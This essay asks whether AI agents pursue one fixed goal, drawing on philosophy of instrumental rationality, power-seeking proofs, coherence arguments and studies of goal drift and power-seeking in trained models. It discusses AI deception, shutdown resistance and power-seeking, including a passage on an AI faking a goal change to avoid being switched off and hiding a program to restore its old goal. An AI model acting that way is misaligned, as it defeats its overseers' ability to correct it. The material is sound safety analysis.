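A wrapper-mind can't give up its final goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* considers someone who can change neither their intention to stay in power nor their belief that they must kill a rival to do so. They can satisfy the norm of instrumental rationality only by intending the killing. A wrapper-mind would be in this position whenever its final goal really required something terrible. Its instrumental goals would be as easy to drop as anyone else's. If it wanted a key only to get out of a room, you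 could persuade it to leave the key behind by showing it an open window it could use instead.

Some philosophers object that giving up an end looks more like escaping the instrumental norm than complying with it, and that the norm shouldn't treat doing so like taking the means to the end. But even if they are right, an agent that can give up its ends can avoid violating the norm in a way that a wrapper-mind can't.

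### Why planners keep their plans

An agent that gave up its ends too readily would finish little. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that we form intentions about the future, instead of deciding what to do when the time comes, because thinking takes time and because we need to coordinate our actions with other people's and with our own at other times.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This plan is partial, so he still has to work out how to get to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limo and leaves only the cab and the bus to compare. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) proposed that AI agents with limited resources should also use their existing plans to limit how much more reasoning they have to do.

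Plans can save thinking only if the agent doesn't keep reconsidering them. Suppose you are on your way to the theatre when you learn about a concert that you would like slightly more. If you stopped to think about it, you would rightly conclude that the concert was better and change your mind. But you would then have to check the concert's starting time, find another way home and perhaps disappoint a friend who is waiting at the theatre. If that trouble outweighs the extra enjoyment, you do better not to reconsider.

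We can't carefully work out whether to reconsider a plan every time something changes, because that would take too much deliberation. Bratman thinks we mostly rely on habits to decide when to reconsider. If those habits serve us well in the long run, sticking to a plan can be reasonable even when reconsidering would have led to a better result.

Bratman later added a second reason for stability, which is that people govern their own lives partly by following through on their decisions. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If he decides to stay and later decides to fight, each choice may reflect something he values. But Bratman thinks the young man governs his life over time less fully by switching than he would by keeping to his first decision.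 The loss is smaller if a larger plan survives, as when a student moves from criminal law to another branch of law but still works towards a law degree.

Bratman says that intentions can be revoked, and in *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) he defends only "a modest plan conservatism". But even this conservatism makes persistence harder to interpret, because an agent that carries on with a goal after learning of a slightly better one may have a fixed final goal, or it may just be sensibly reluctant to start planning again.

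### What the norm leaves open

The means-end norm doesn't determine what an agent should want. Kolodny and Brunero imagine a madman who intends to start a nuclear war and knows he has to press a button to do it. It is coherent for him to intend to press the button, and equally coherent for someone who wants to prevent the war to stay away from it.

Reasons can pass from ends to means only if there are already reasons to pursue the ends. The ends therefore have to come from something other than instrumental rationality, though some philosophers think it is the only kind of practical rationality. Similarly, improving A*'s search would help it find routes more quickly, but it would still need to be given a destination.

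An agent can also act as the norm requires without having explicit goals. The norm is strictly about intentions and beliefs, but an agent that follows a good table of moves, or an expert who checks the plug out of habit, takes the necessary means just as a planner would.

Even a planner can't rely on explicit goals alone. Imagine someone who wants to catch a train and knows that they must leave now, but doesn't act on this. Giving them a further goal, "Take the means to my goals," wouldn't help, because they would fail to take the means to that goal as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to the tortoise in a story by Lewis Carroll, who accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion, however many premises Achilles adds. Instrumental rationality therefore has to involve a disposition to act on one's goals, not just an additional goal. The search algorithm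 A*, for example, doesn't need a goal of finding short routes, because its procedure already finds them.

Planners routinely create explicit instrumental goals, or subgoals, such as reaching the halfway point of a route through a maze. But they would create the same subgoals whether they were pursuing a final goal of their own or following an instruction, so explicit subgoals are weaker evidence for an explicit final goal than they might seem.

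Suppose 95% of agents with a lasting final goal would fetch a key to open a locked door, and so would 90% of agents that have only the task someone just gave them. If you think the two kinds of agent are equally common, seeing an agent fetch the key should raise your estimate of the probability that it has a lasting final goal from 50% to only about 51%.

We learn more from what an agent does when a subgoal stops being useful. Kolodny and Brunero borrow an example about Kenny, who needs to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. He could bake a giant loaf, but that would leave no flour for the cake. If Kenny wants the loaf only for the display, he should make a smaller one. If he makes the giant loaf anyway, he may have planned badly, or he may care about the bread for reasons other than the display.

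### Why different goals can favour the same means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same instrumental goals, such as surviving, acquiring resources, gathering information and keeping one's options open, are useful for a wide range of final goals. For example, money can help you travel, study or look after your family, and you need to stay alive to achieve almost any goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom are the best-known early advocates of the claim. Many people worry about instrumental convergence because an AI with a harmless-sounding final goal, such as fetching coffee, could still have a reason to resist being switched off, since it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off.

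Convergence makes it harder to work out an agent's final goal from what it does. If almost any goal would lead an agent to collect money, you learn very little about its goal by watching it do so. METR, an independent AI evaluator, found in August 2026 that agents in one evaluation seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. That information could be useful to agents with many different aims.

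Nor does an agent need a fixed final goal to pursue these means. The person who loved spaceships at eight and the theory of spin glasses at thirty would have found money useful at both ages. An agent that expects its goals to change might be especially keen to keep its options open, because it doesn't yet know what it will want. On the other hand, an agent that cares only about its current task, and will finish it in an hour, has little reason to save for next year. (Whether an agent also has a reason to protect its present goals from change is a separate question.)

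### What Tarsney proves about power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) aims to make the claim about convergence precise. The agents in its proofs give every possible final outcome a score and always choose the option with the highest expected score, which is the average weighted by probability. They are certain that their scores will never change. Tarsney assumes that we know nothing about the scores except that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, and no other pattern of scores is ruled out.

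In Tarsney's sense, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or make them more likely. Suppose one café serves tea and coffee, and another serves tea, coffee and juice. If we ignore ties, a third of agents with random tastes like juice best and go to the second café. The rest can get their favourite at either café, so they toss a coin. Two thirds of agents end up at the café with more options.

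Sometimes every agent prefers more power. Suppose a faulty drinks machine gives you the drink you choose 50% of the time and each of the other two 25% of the time. A better machine gives you your choice 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. Unless you like all three drinks equally, you will prefer the better machine and be willing to pay at least a little to use it. Tarsney suggests that resources such as money and computing power can likewise make an agent more likely to get what it wants, although it is an idealisation to suppose that they help with every possible goal.

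Survival fits the same pattern, because a destroyed agent can't choose anything, while a surviving one could still do nothing, with roughly the same result as being destroyed. Free information can't hurt such an agent either, because it can always ignore it.

Most real choices involve giving up some options to get others, and the proofs are much less helpful for these choices. Suppose there are four drinks and you can have one of two powers. With the veto, you rule out one drink and get one of the other three at random. With the boost, you get the drink you choose half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time.

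| | Chance of a drink you like with the veto | Chance of a drink you like with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| **You like everything except juice** | 100% | 83% |
| **You like only coffee** | 33% | 50% |

The first person should take the veto, and the second should take the boost. You can't predict which power most agents of a certain type will choose unless you know whether they tend to be easy or hard to please. Tarsney uses an example like this to prove that no way of ranking all possible situations by power can predict what random agents are likely to prefer.

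The exception is an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could not expect to do better in any other situation, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. So the proofs matter more if some future AI will have a good chance of getting close to absolute power than if AI agents will live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people fall far short of it and seeking power usually carries great risks.

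### What Thorstad denies

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Certain things, such as money, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish the third claim, the one that would make power-seeking AI an existential risk. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. Similarly, an agent that cares about several things may find power useful and still refuse to sacrifice much of what else it values to get it.

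The formal part of Thorstad's critique addresses a 2021 theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues, not Tarsney's proofs. In one of their examples, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Shutting down leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, while each room has several states to move between. Turner and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to swap the rewards between states, at least as many favour entering a room as favour shutting down. They infer that agents will tend to avoid being shut down.

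Thorstad answers with a third destination, Dreamland, which the agent can never leave but which contains a huge number of connected, harmless states, such as counting sheep. If having more states to move between makes a place more attractive, we should expect most agents to go to Dreamland, and we could make them safe by building it. If a clever agent would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as being switched off, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

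Thorstad also asks why it matters what an agent would do if someone swapped its values. Suppose you score helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those scores swapped would rob her, but this doesn't mean you came close to being that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of swaps that favour crime without making you more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, even if most possible goals favour seizing power, training might rarely produce an AI with such a goal.

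Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than you might expect, and mainly about how much we know about the goals that training produces. Tarsney proves that power is attractive to agents whose goals are fixed and, as far as we know, random, but gives no argument that real AI agents will have random goals and accepts that they might turn out to be harmless. Thorstad doesn't dispute that power is useful, but denies that anyone has shown that real agents are likely to seek catastrophic amounts of it. Tarsney considers what follows if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals, while Thorstad thinks we can expect capable AIs trained on human writing to understand a good deal of morality.

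Some of Thorstad's evidence for that is weak. GPT-4o, a language model, said that it wouldn't infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but an agent can know what people value without making it a goal.

Thorstad's bank robbery example also shows how an agent's scruples limit where Tarsney's simplest results apply. Robbing a bank may make someone rich, but it rules out having got rich honestly. If an agent cares how it gets power as well as what it can do afterwards, seizing power rules out some outcomes as well as making others possible, so it may not count as an increase in power in the simplest sense. Tarsney leaves open what happens if agents are averse to certain actions in this way.

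### Power-seeking during one model's training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested how training affects behaviours such as deception, evading shutdown and hacking in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model whose developers released copies from different points in training. They gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks, designed to test for signs of such behaviours, and used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each response showed any.

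The model first learned to imitate example responses, then learned from comparisons between better and worse ones. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in maths and coding.

| Point in training | Tasks with instrumental behaviour | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 of 76 | 25.0% | 16% to 36% |
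| After learning from comparisons | 29 of 76 | 38.2% | 28% to 49% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 35 of 76 | 46.1% | 34% to 58% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 of 76 | 11.8% | 5% to 20% |

Most of the rise from 25.0% to 46.1% happened before reinforcement learning began. The rest of the rise amounts to six tasks and could easily be chance. The later fall is more convincing because it continued through the last several copies. A larger model in the same family also fell from 35.5% after imitating examples to 22.4% at the end of training, although Alparslan and colleagues tested it only at those two points.

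Alparslan and colleagues suggest that getting a maths problem right gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid being switched off. If so, the result may not carry over to training an agent on long projects where extra resources would help. Both models come from one family, and the test has only 76 tasks. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of responses at the end of training but on only 55% at step 200, so the height of the peak is especially uncertain. The p-values for the overall drop differ between the paper's abstract and its main text, though all are below 0.05.

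The tests often also supply the goal. In one, the model manages a team and has to maximise productivity. A team member falls ill, and the prompt warns that the boss will be angry and may replace the model if the project looks likely to fail. If the model hides the problem, it is using dishonest means to pursue a goal the prompt gave it, which is little evidence that it has a final goal of its own. The lower rate at the end of training is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have become less inclined to consider such means or only less likely to write about them.

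## Does consistency push a planner towards one fixed goal?

Some people expect advanced AI agents to end up with a single goal because of what consistency demands, whatever their training rewarded and however they reflect on their habits. If an agent's preferences clash, it will waste money, time or whatever else it cares about. Capable agents should therefore become consistent, and a fully consistent agent looks a lot like an agent with one goal. The coherence argument, as people call it, goes like this:

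1. Others can exploit an agent whose preferences are inconsistent.
2. Capable agents avoid exploitation.
3. So capable agents have preferences that fit expected-utility theory.
4. So they act as if they were maximising a single function.
5. So they have one fixed goal.

### A money pump

Suppose an AI assistant books your desk at work and has £30 to spend on fees. It prefers the quiet desk to the window desk, the large desk to the quiet desk, and the window desk to the large desk. It will pay £1 each time to swap to a desk it prefers.

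| Swap | Gives up | Gets | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | window desk | quiet desk | £29 |
| 2 | quiet desk | large desk | £28 |
| 3 | large desk | window desk | £27 |

The assistant now has the window desk again, but £3 less. After 30 swaps, it has the same desk and no money left. If it had scored the desks 1, 2 and 3 and paid only for a desk with a higher score, it would have stopped after two swaps at most.

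This is a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson requires that the agent know in advance what choices it will face. Otherwise you could blame the loss on the agent's ignorance instead of its preferences.

Most real choices also involve risk. Expected-utility theory gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and recommends the option with the highest average, weighted by probability. If the large desk is worth 10, the quiet desk 6 and the window desk 0, then a 70% chance of the large desk and a 30% chance of the window desk is worth 7, which beats having the quiet desk for certain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this pattern if and only if they meet four conditions:

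- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might give it A to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

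The desk-booking assistant violates transitivity, but the theorem doesn't show that it can be exploited. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviews the theorems usually cited for the coherence argument and finds none proving that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid strategies that are worse, by its own standards, than an available alternative. Proving that requires separate money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions that may be false.

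### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Adam Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of a flood, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That seems odd, but the agent isn't certain to lose anything by it.

Completeness matters more, because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions all assume it, including a weaker argument for continuity that involves no certain loss. Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to choose something, because it can lack a preference between two options either by being indifferent or by having a gap in its preferences. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. But if you have a gap between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album,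 adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer the egg.

Sensible people can look inconsistent when their preferences have gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) discusses people who have to say which of two AI answers they prefer when they can't compare them. They may choose differently on different days, and an AI that learns from their choices will model them as irrational.

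Gaps in your preferences can also expose you to a money pump. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar. You swap them for the album, which you don't consider worse, and then swap the album for the egg alone, so you end up a dollar poorer. Your preferences allowed these swaps but didn't require them. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, you would keep the album. The policy never makes you act against your preferences if they are transitive, you know what trades are coming, and you can predict your own choices.

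Doody says in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that agents with gaps in their preferences are already vulnerable to money pumps. Thornley agrees if this means only that such agents could make the losing trades without going against their preferences. A more practical objection is that real agents rarely know what trades are coming. Thornley would blame any resulting loss on their ignorance, but a complete ranking might have prevented it.

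### Would an agent fill the gaps?

John Wentworth and David Lorell give the best reply in *Why Not Subagents?*, which argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. The pair will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but not mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni.

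They can do better by making a deal. Suppose John lets 10 mushroom pizzas become anchovy, and David lets 10 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. They eat as much anchovy as before, but 10 mushroom pizzas have become pepperoni, which both of them prefer. If each person gains a point for every place a pizza moves up his ranking and loses one for every place it moves down, John loses 10 points on the first change and gains 20 on the second, while David gains 20 and loses 10. If they keep making such deals, they will end up acting like one person with a complete ranking.

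Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David have to expect the same offers, and that in the simplest version the two think ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only this short-sighted veto rule. An agent could plan its trades instead.

Sami Petersen develops this answer in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent in the paper considers whole plans and may choose any plan that isn't worse than another available plan. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids sure losses, even under uncertainty, and never has to fill all the gaps in its preferences, however many choices it makes. For example, a mule that can't compare hay with water might start walking towards the hay. You can then predict where it will end up, but it hasn't come to prefer hay to water.

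Some researchers want to create gaps on purpose. For *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They designed the reward so that an agent would collect as many coins as it could in a run of any given length, but have no preference between runs of different lengths. This lack of preference is a gap rather than indifference, because an extra coin in the longer run shouldn't change it. They concluded that the method may be a promising way to stop agents resisting shutdown.

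So an agent can avoid exploitation without ranking all its options. But if it trades without planning far ahead, the pizza deal still gives it a reason to fill some of the gaps in its ranking.

### How much does exploitation matter?

Bales also doubts that capable agents will avoid all exploitation. Company boards face strong competition, but many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. For example, three directors might rank projects X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, ZXY and YZX. The board would then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. The desk-booking assistant has the same kind of preferences, but they don't usually bankrupt companies.

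To exploit these preferences, someone would have to know about them, want to take advantage of them and be able to offer the right trades. They might find it easier to lie, make threats or use their better knowledge of the stock market, and perfectly consistent preferences wouldn't protect the agent from any of these. Consistency is also hard to achieve, because working out the expected utility of every option can take an impossible amount of computation. Developers could instead put that effort into teaching the agent about finance.

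Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that an agent can lose out even without an enemy. An agent that keeps walking in circles will reach fewer of its destinations, and training that scores results will penalise this. This seems right, but it applies mainly to inconsistencies that make the agent do worse in situations it often meets. Bales accepts a version of the argument with that limit, in which the risk of exploitation pushes agents some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in common situations.

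### Acting as if you had a goal

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that the arguments for consistency don't show that an agent will pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Even if a capable agent becomes fully consistent, he argues, this tells you little, because any behaviour maximises some function. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches perfectly maximises a function that gives a score of 1 to the exact twitches it makes and 0 to everything else.

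We can use the same trick to defend the desk-booking assistant's choices, since it may have wanted to try each desk in turn and thought £3 was a fair price. Likewise, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them.

The best reply is Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), which accepts that any behaviour can be described as consistent but points out that the agent may still be inconsistent internally. Suppose an assistant buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, switches to a $7 one that includes morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that you will go only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week and can't use the morning classes. The assistant might have wanted exactly this. But if it wants you to have money and a good membership, and keeps changing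 how much it values each, it has a reason to make its preferences consistent.

Grace also compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but you would expect only the arguing couple to drive off eventually.

Grace expects agents that make their preferences consistent to end up with similar but less wasteful ones. If an agent will trade anything between 10 and 15 blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting some strange sequence of trades. One critic answered that we know too little about minds to identify preferences without looking at behaviour, which would bring back Shah's problem. This is a fair criticism of the general argument, but experiments like those on Sokoban networks at least show how researchers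 can look for plans and goals inside an agent.

The argument also works only if the agent cares about outcomes. For example, teenagers running a pretend stock market might not care about ending up with lots of fake money, but love making prices match their favourite funny numbers. They would leave easy profits everywhere without frustrating any of their preferences. One reply was that they would soon run out of money and leave the market to more consistent traders, but that would happen only if they needed the money to keep playing.

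Even an agent that cares about outcomes can act as if it had a goal without representing one. Suppose the desk-booking assistant follows the rule "Never pay to change desks." Nobody can pump money out of it this way, and you could describe it as maximising its savings. But it needn't represent savings or rank the desks, so its goal of saving money could be implicit. The original assistant, by contrast, could have had an explicit goal at every step, such as "Get the quiet desk," and still lost all its money.

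The same gap exists for larger systems. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post accepts that a mature civilisation should act like a wrapper-mind, but doesn't think it has to be structured like one inside. It could consist of many humanlike minds that have reached a bargain. Similarly, you can describe a ball's path by applying Newton's laws at each moment or by finding the path that minimises a quantity called action. Using the second method doesn't require supposing that the ball contains a goal of minimising action.

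### Gandhi and the werewolf

Being consistent at one time doesn't mean an agent will have the same goal later. The usual argument that goals stay fixed uses the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill if he took it.

An agent is reflectively stable if it would leave its goals and its way of choosing unchanged when given the chance to redesign itself. For example, an AI that wants paperclips would judge a proposal to make it want thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, and would usually reject it.

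The argument assumes that a goal already determines the decision. nostalgebraist agrees that a wrapper-mind would protect its goal, but points out that this doesn't explain how an agent would become a wrapper-mind. Suppose someone offers you a pill that would make you love running. Whether you take it might depend on whether you were thinking about your health or your warm bed. Gandhi might have refused the murder pill and still been open to arguments about many of his other values.

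Rob Bensinger, who works on AI safety, thinks that even if an agent's goals change, each temporary version of it would like its goals to be stable, although the versions would disagree about whose goals to keep. He imagines Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon. Alice and the werewolf want very different things, so once Alice is able to, she will try to chain up the werewolf, cure herself or change what the werewolf wants. Or the two could agree to become one agent with a compromise goal, which both might prefer to a future in which Alice keeps turning a switch on and the werewolf keeps turning it off.

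This explains how an agent could develop a fixed goal without starting with one. But it applies only if Alice and the werewolf want incompatible things, care about what happens when the other is in control, and can do something about it. If Alice cared only about the current day, she would have no reason to buy chains. If the werewolf just wanted to run in the woods while Alice would otherwise be asleep, she might not mind.

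Bales mentions democracies as another case. One government can prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the next Z to X. This wastes effort, but many countries tolerate it, and most parties don't try to bind their successors.

### When changing a goal makes sense

Even if a goal determines what an agent does, that goal may not have to stay fixed. For example, a satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. Suppose a satisficer wants at least 100 paperclips and doesn't care about having more. If you offer it a pill that would also make it love stamps, it can accept, as long as it still expects to get its 100 paperclips. It has no reason to take the pill and no strong reason to refuse it. It could even agree to become a paperclip maximiser, so satisficing doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay moderate.

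An agent's goal can also include continuing to learn what to want. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 95% chance that fetching you a coffee is worth 1 point, and a 5% chance that it has misunderstood you and would do damage worth −1,000 points. Fetching the coffee has an expected value of 0.95 − 50 = −49.05, so the robot should ask you first. Its working goals can change whenever you correct it. You could still say that it has a fixed goal of doing what you want, but that goal leaves it much more open to persuasion than a goal of maximising paperclips would.

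Another commenter on nostalgebraist's post imagines a paperclip maximiser that has to learn from people what a paperclip is. It discovers that paperclips are for holding paper together, so it makes sure that people and paper keep existing. The commenter asks whether this is still a wrapper-mind. It would be one if its rule for learning could never change, even if its idea of a paperclip did. An agent whose goal can change isn't necessarily reasonable. For example, someone else in the discussion describes a paperclip maximiser that switches to staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat.

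An agent that knows it will learn new values may also try to influence what it learns. If a robot finds cleaning easier than gardening, it might hide the spade before asking which you want done. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes this conflict between an agent's present values and the ones it might learn, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent with no motive to manipulate the learning process.

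One counterexample is an agent that changes its goal because the change serves its current goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) say this is likely only if the agent expects the change to advance its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and has a goal that others can at least partly observe.

Suppose an AI cares only about paperclips, and its worried makers may switch it off. If it keeps this goal, there is a 10% chance that they will leave it on, in which case it will make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips. If it changes itself to care equally about paperclips and its makers' wishes, there is a 90% chance that they will leave it on, in which case it will make 500 tonnes. It can expect to make 100 tonnes if it keeps its old goal and 450 if it changes, so it should change even though it cares only about paperclips.

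It would do even better if it could convince its makers that it had changed when it hadn't. Miller and colleagues therefore expect others to look for evidence of change that is hard to fake, and to worry that the AI has hidden a program that will restore its old goal.

An AI can also end up opposing its original goal through a series of changes that each made sense by the goal it had at the time. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and agree to value both things equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They might agree because they expect enough extra thumbtacks to make up for losing the paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser would then hate paperclips. It could have prevented this by promising never to make a change that was bad by its original goal, but its allies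 might then have trusted it less.

How common this would be depends on how powerful the agent is. An AI far stronger than everyone around it gains little by changing its goals, because it doesn't have to worry about how others treat it. Miller and colleagues think that AIs in extreme competition might give up almost all of their original goals and end up with nearly identical ones that help them survive. Each of those AIs would still maximise one function at a time, but that function wouldn't stay fixed.

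### Where the pressure is strongest

Vladimir Nesov, among others, told nostalgebraist that capable AIs would eventually become or build wrapper-minds. He argues that a wrapper-mind would be the most efficient way for them to pursue their aims across the universe, and that doing without one would waste enormous opportunities. Alex Turner asks why consistent decisions would require a wrapper-mind, and where the pressure to become one would come from. He adds that nobody seems to have observed a trained network with a single goal that is active in every situation.

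Grace suggests three pressures towards consistency: agents may want to fix their own inconsistencies, the processes that create them may favour consistency, and consistent agents may outcompete others. Grace doesn't know how strong these pressures are. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, but computers can be much easier to modify than people.

Sometimes the pressure towards one fixed goal comes only from outside the agent. An agent that always values red balls more on Tuesdays is consistent and has no reason of its own to change. But if you have just refused to buy a red ball for $13 and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, you have a reason to change the AI.

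The pressure to be consistent should be strongest on an agent that cares about lasting outcomes, has several aims competing for the same resources, and can notice and correct its own waste. For example, an AI that runs a company's budget for years would lose money whenever it valued the same thing differently in two departments, and its owners would also want to fix this. It would probably develop steadier trade-offs between the company's many aims. These trade-offs wouldn't have to come from one simple purpose, and the owners could still change them. A language-model agent that books a flight in the morning and fixes a website in the afternoon has much less to reconcile, because its two goals don't have to compete.

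## Are people and AI agents well described as pursuing one fixed goal?

Someone working out how to get to the airport by six looks a lot like a wrapper-mind. They have one goal, it doesn't change while they think, and everything they know about trains and traffic serves it. Over forty years, the same person looks nothing like one. So it helps to check each assumption of the wrapper-mind model separately, and to say what period the check covers:

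- One goal: everything the agent pursues is part of a single goal or a means to it.
- Fixed: the goal stays the same throughout the period.
- In overall control: the goal determines which abilities and habits the agent uses, and can overrule them.
- Closed to revision: nothing the agent could learn, think or hear would change the goal.

A goal can stay fixed and still be open to revision. If you support the same football team all your life, your loyalty is fixed, but a bad enough scandal might have ended it. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on nostalgebraist's post, compares wrapper-minds to people with what Plato called tyrannical souls, in whom a single desire rules everything else. But Kokotajlo thinks whether discussion or learning could ever change what a wrapper-mind wants matters more than how many things it wants.

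It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a goal is closed to revision. Another commenter points out that a superintelligent AI might already have thought of every argument you could offer and changed its mind whenever one was good enough. You would then never persuade it of anything, even though its goals had once been open to argument.

### People

The table applies the checks to someone who has a plane to catch.

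| | Working out the route | Getting to the airport | A lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One goal** | Yes | Mostly | No |
| **Fixed** | Yes | Usually | No |
| **In overall control** | Mostly | Partly | No |
| **Closed to revision** | Only while planning | No | No |

On the way, the traveller might stop for a coffee, which doesn't help them catch the plane, or absent-mindedly take the turning for work. If they hear that their mother is in hospital, they will probably abandon the trip.

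Thane Ruthenis also treats the answer as a matter of degree. People certainly aren't wrapper-minds, because they switch targets all the time and their values drift. But they are able to act like one, and whenever they use general-purpose problem-solving, they are essentially reasoning as a wrapper-mind would. They can also choose to act this way for longer, as far as their willpower allows, if they badly want something, such as to earn their first million dollars or avert human extinction. Ruthenis sees a trade-off between having more resources to spend on whatever they value, which comes from gathering them consistently, and being free to change and be inconsistent, which people also value as part of being human.

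An agent can easily pass the checks during a single planning run. A* passes them whenever it searches for a route through a maze, but we can't tell from this what it will search for next. Behavior over longer periods is more informative. Suppose a woman decides to put her company before everything else until she has made a million dollars. For two years she may act like a wrapper-mind, with one fixed goal that controls nearly everything she does. But she isn't one, because she adopted that goal for other reasons, such as wanting security for her children, and would drop it if one of them fell seriously ill.

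Alex Turner applies shard theory's view of human values, as active only in certain contexts, to an example from nostalgebraist, who imagines a parent who claims to love their child unconditionally and then learns of a machine that turns people's brains into Napoleon's. The parent probably wouldn't love the resulting Napoleon. For nostalgebraist, this shows that our values have to be open to revision, as our beliefs are. Turner doesn't think the parent's value has changed at all. It was only ever active when the parent thought of someone sufficiently like the child they came to love, and now the parent describes it more accurately. (Turner agrees that values also change, as when someone gets over a phobia.)

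On Turner's account, then, a value could stay the same for decades and still not control a person's behavior overall, because it has no influence in many of the situations the person faces.

Someone could reply that all this describes one complicated goal. A commenter suggests that many of our values amount to doing what people we respect do, so they seem to change when our beliefs about society change. For example, someone who moves to Japan and starts taking off their shoes indoors may have wanted to be polite all along. This explanation works well for the shoes, but it is less convincing for nostalgebraist's example of the child who loves spaceships and grows up to love the theory of spin glasses. A fixed goal like "Study whatever fascinates me" could cover that change, but it would fit almost any other change of interests too.

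### Do agents keep an assigned goal?

Language-model agents usually get their goal from a prompt, and a different prompt gives them a different goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested how easily the goal changes in a stock-trading simulation. They told agents to maximise profits for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the original instructions to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models they tested took up the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, although a version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched.

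*Technical Report* measured how far AI agents in a simulation drifted from their assigned goals. In some runs, the experimenters told an agent to pursue profits temporarily, as a means to cutting emissions later. They then compared its investments with those it would have made without the temporary phase. For example, if an agent would have put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies but put in only 60%, its drift score was 0.2. The agents that kept pursuing profits after the temporary phase may just have been continuing a pattern.

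All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly. They drifted more by failing to sell their old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. The models seemed to keep pursuing the instrumental goal of making money after it no longer served its purpose, as you would expect if an agent had begun to value money for its own sake.

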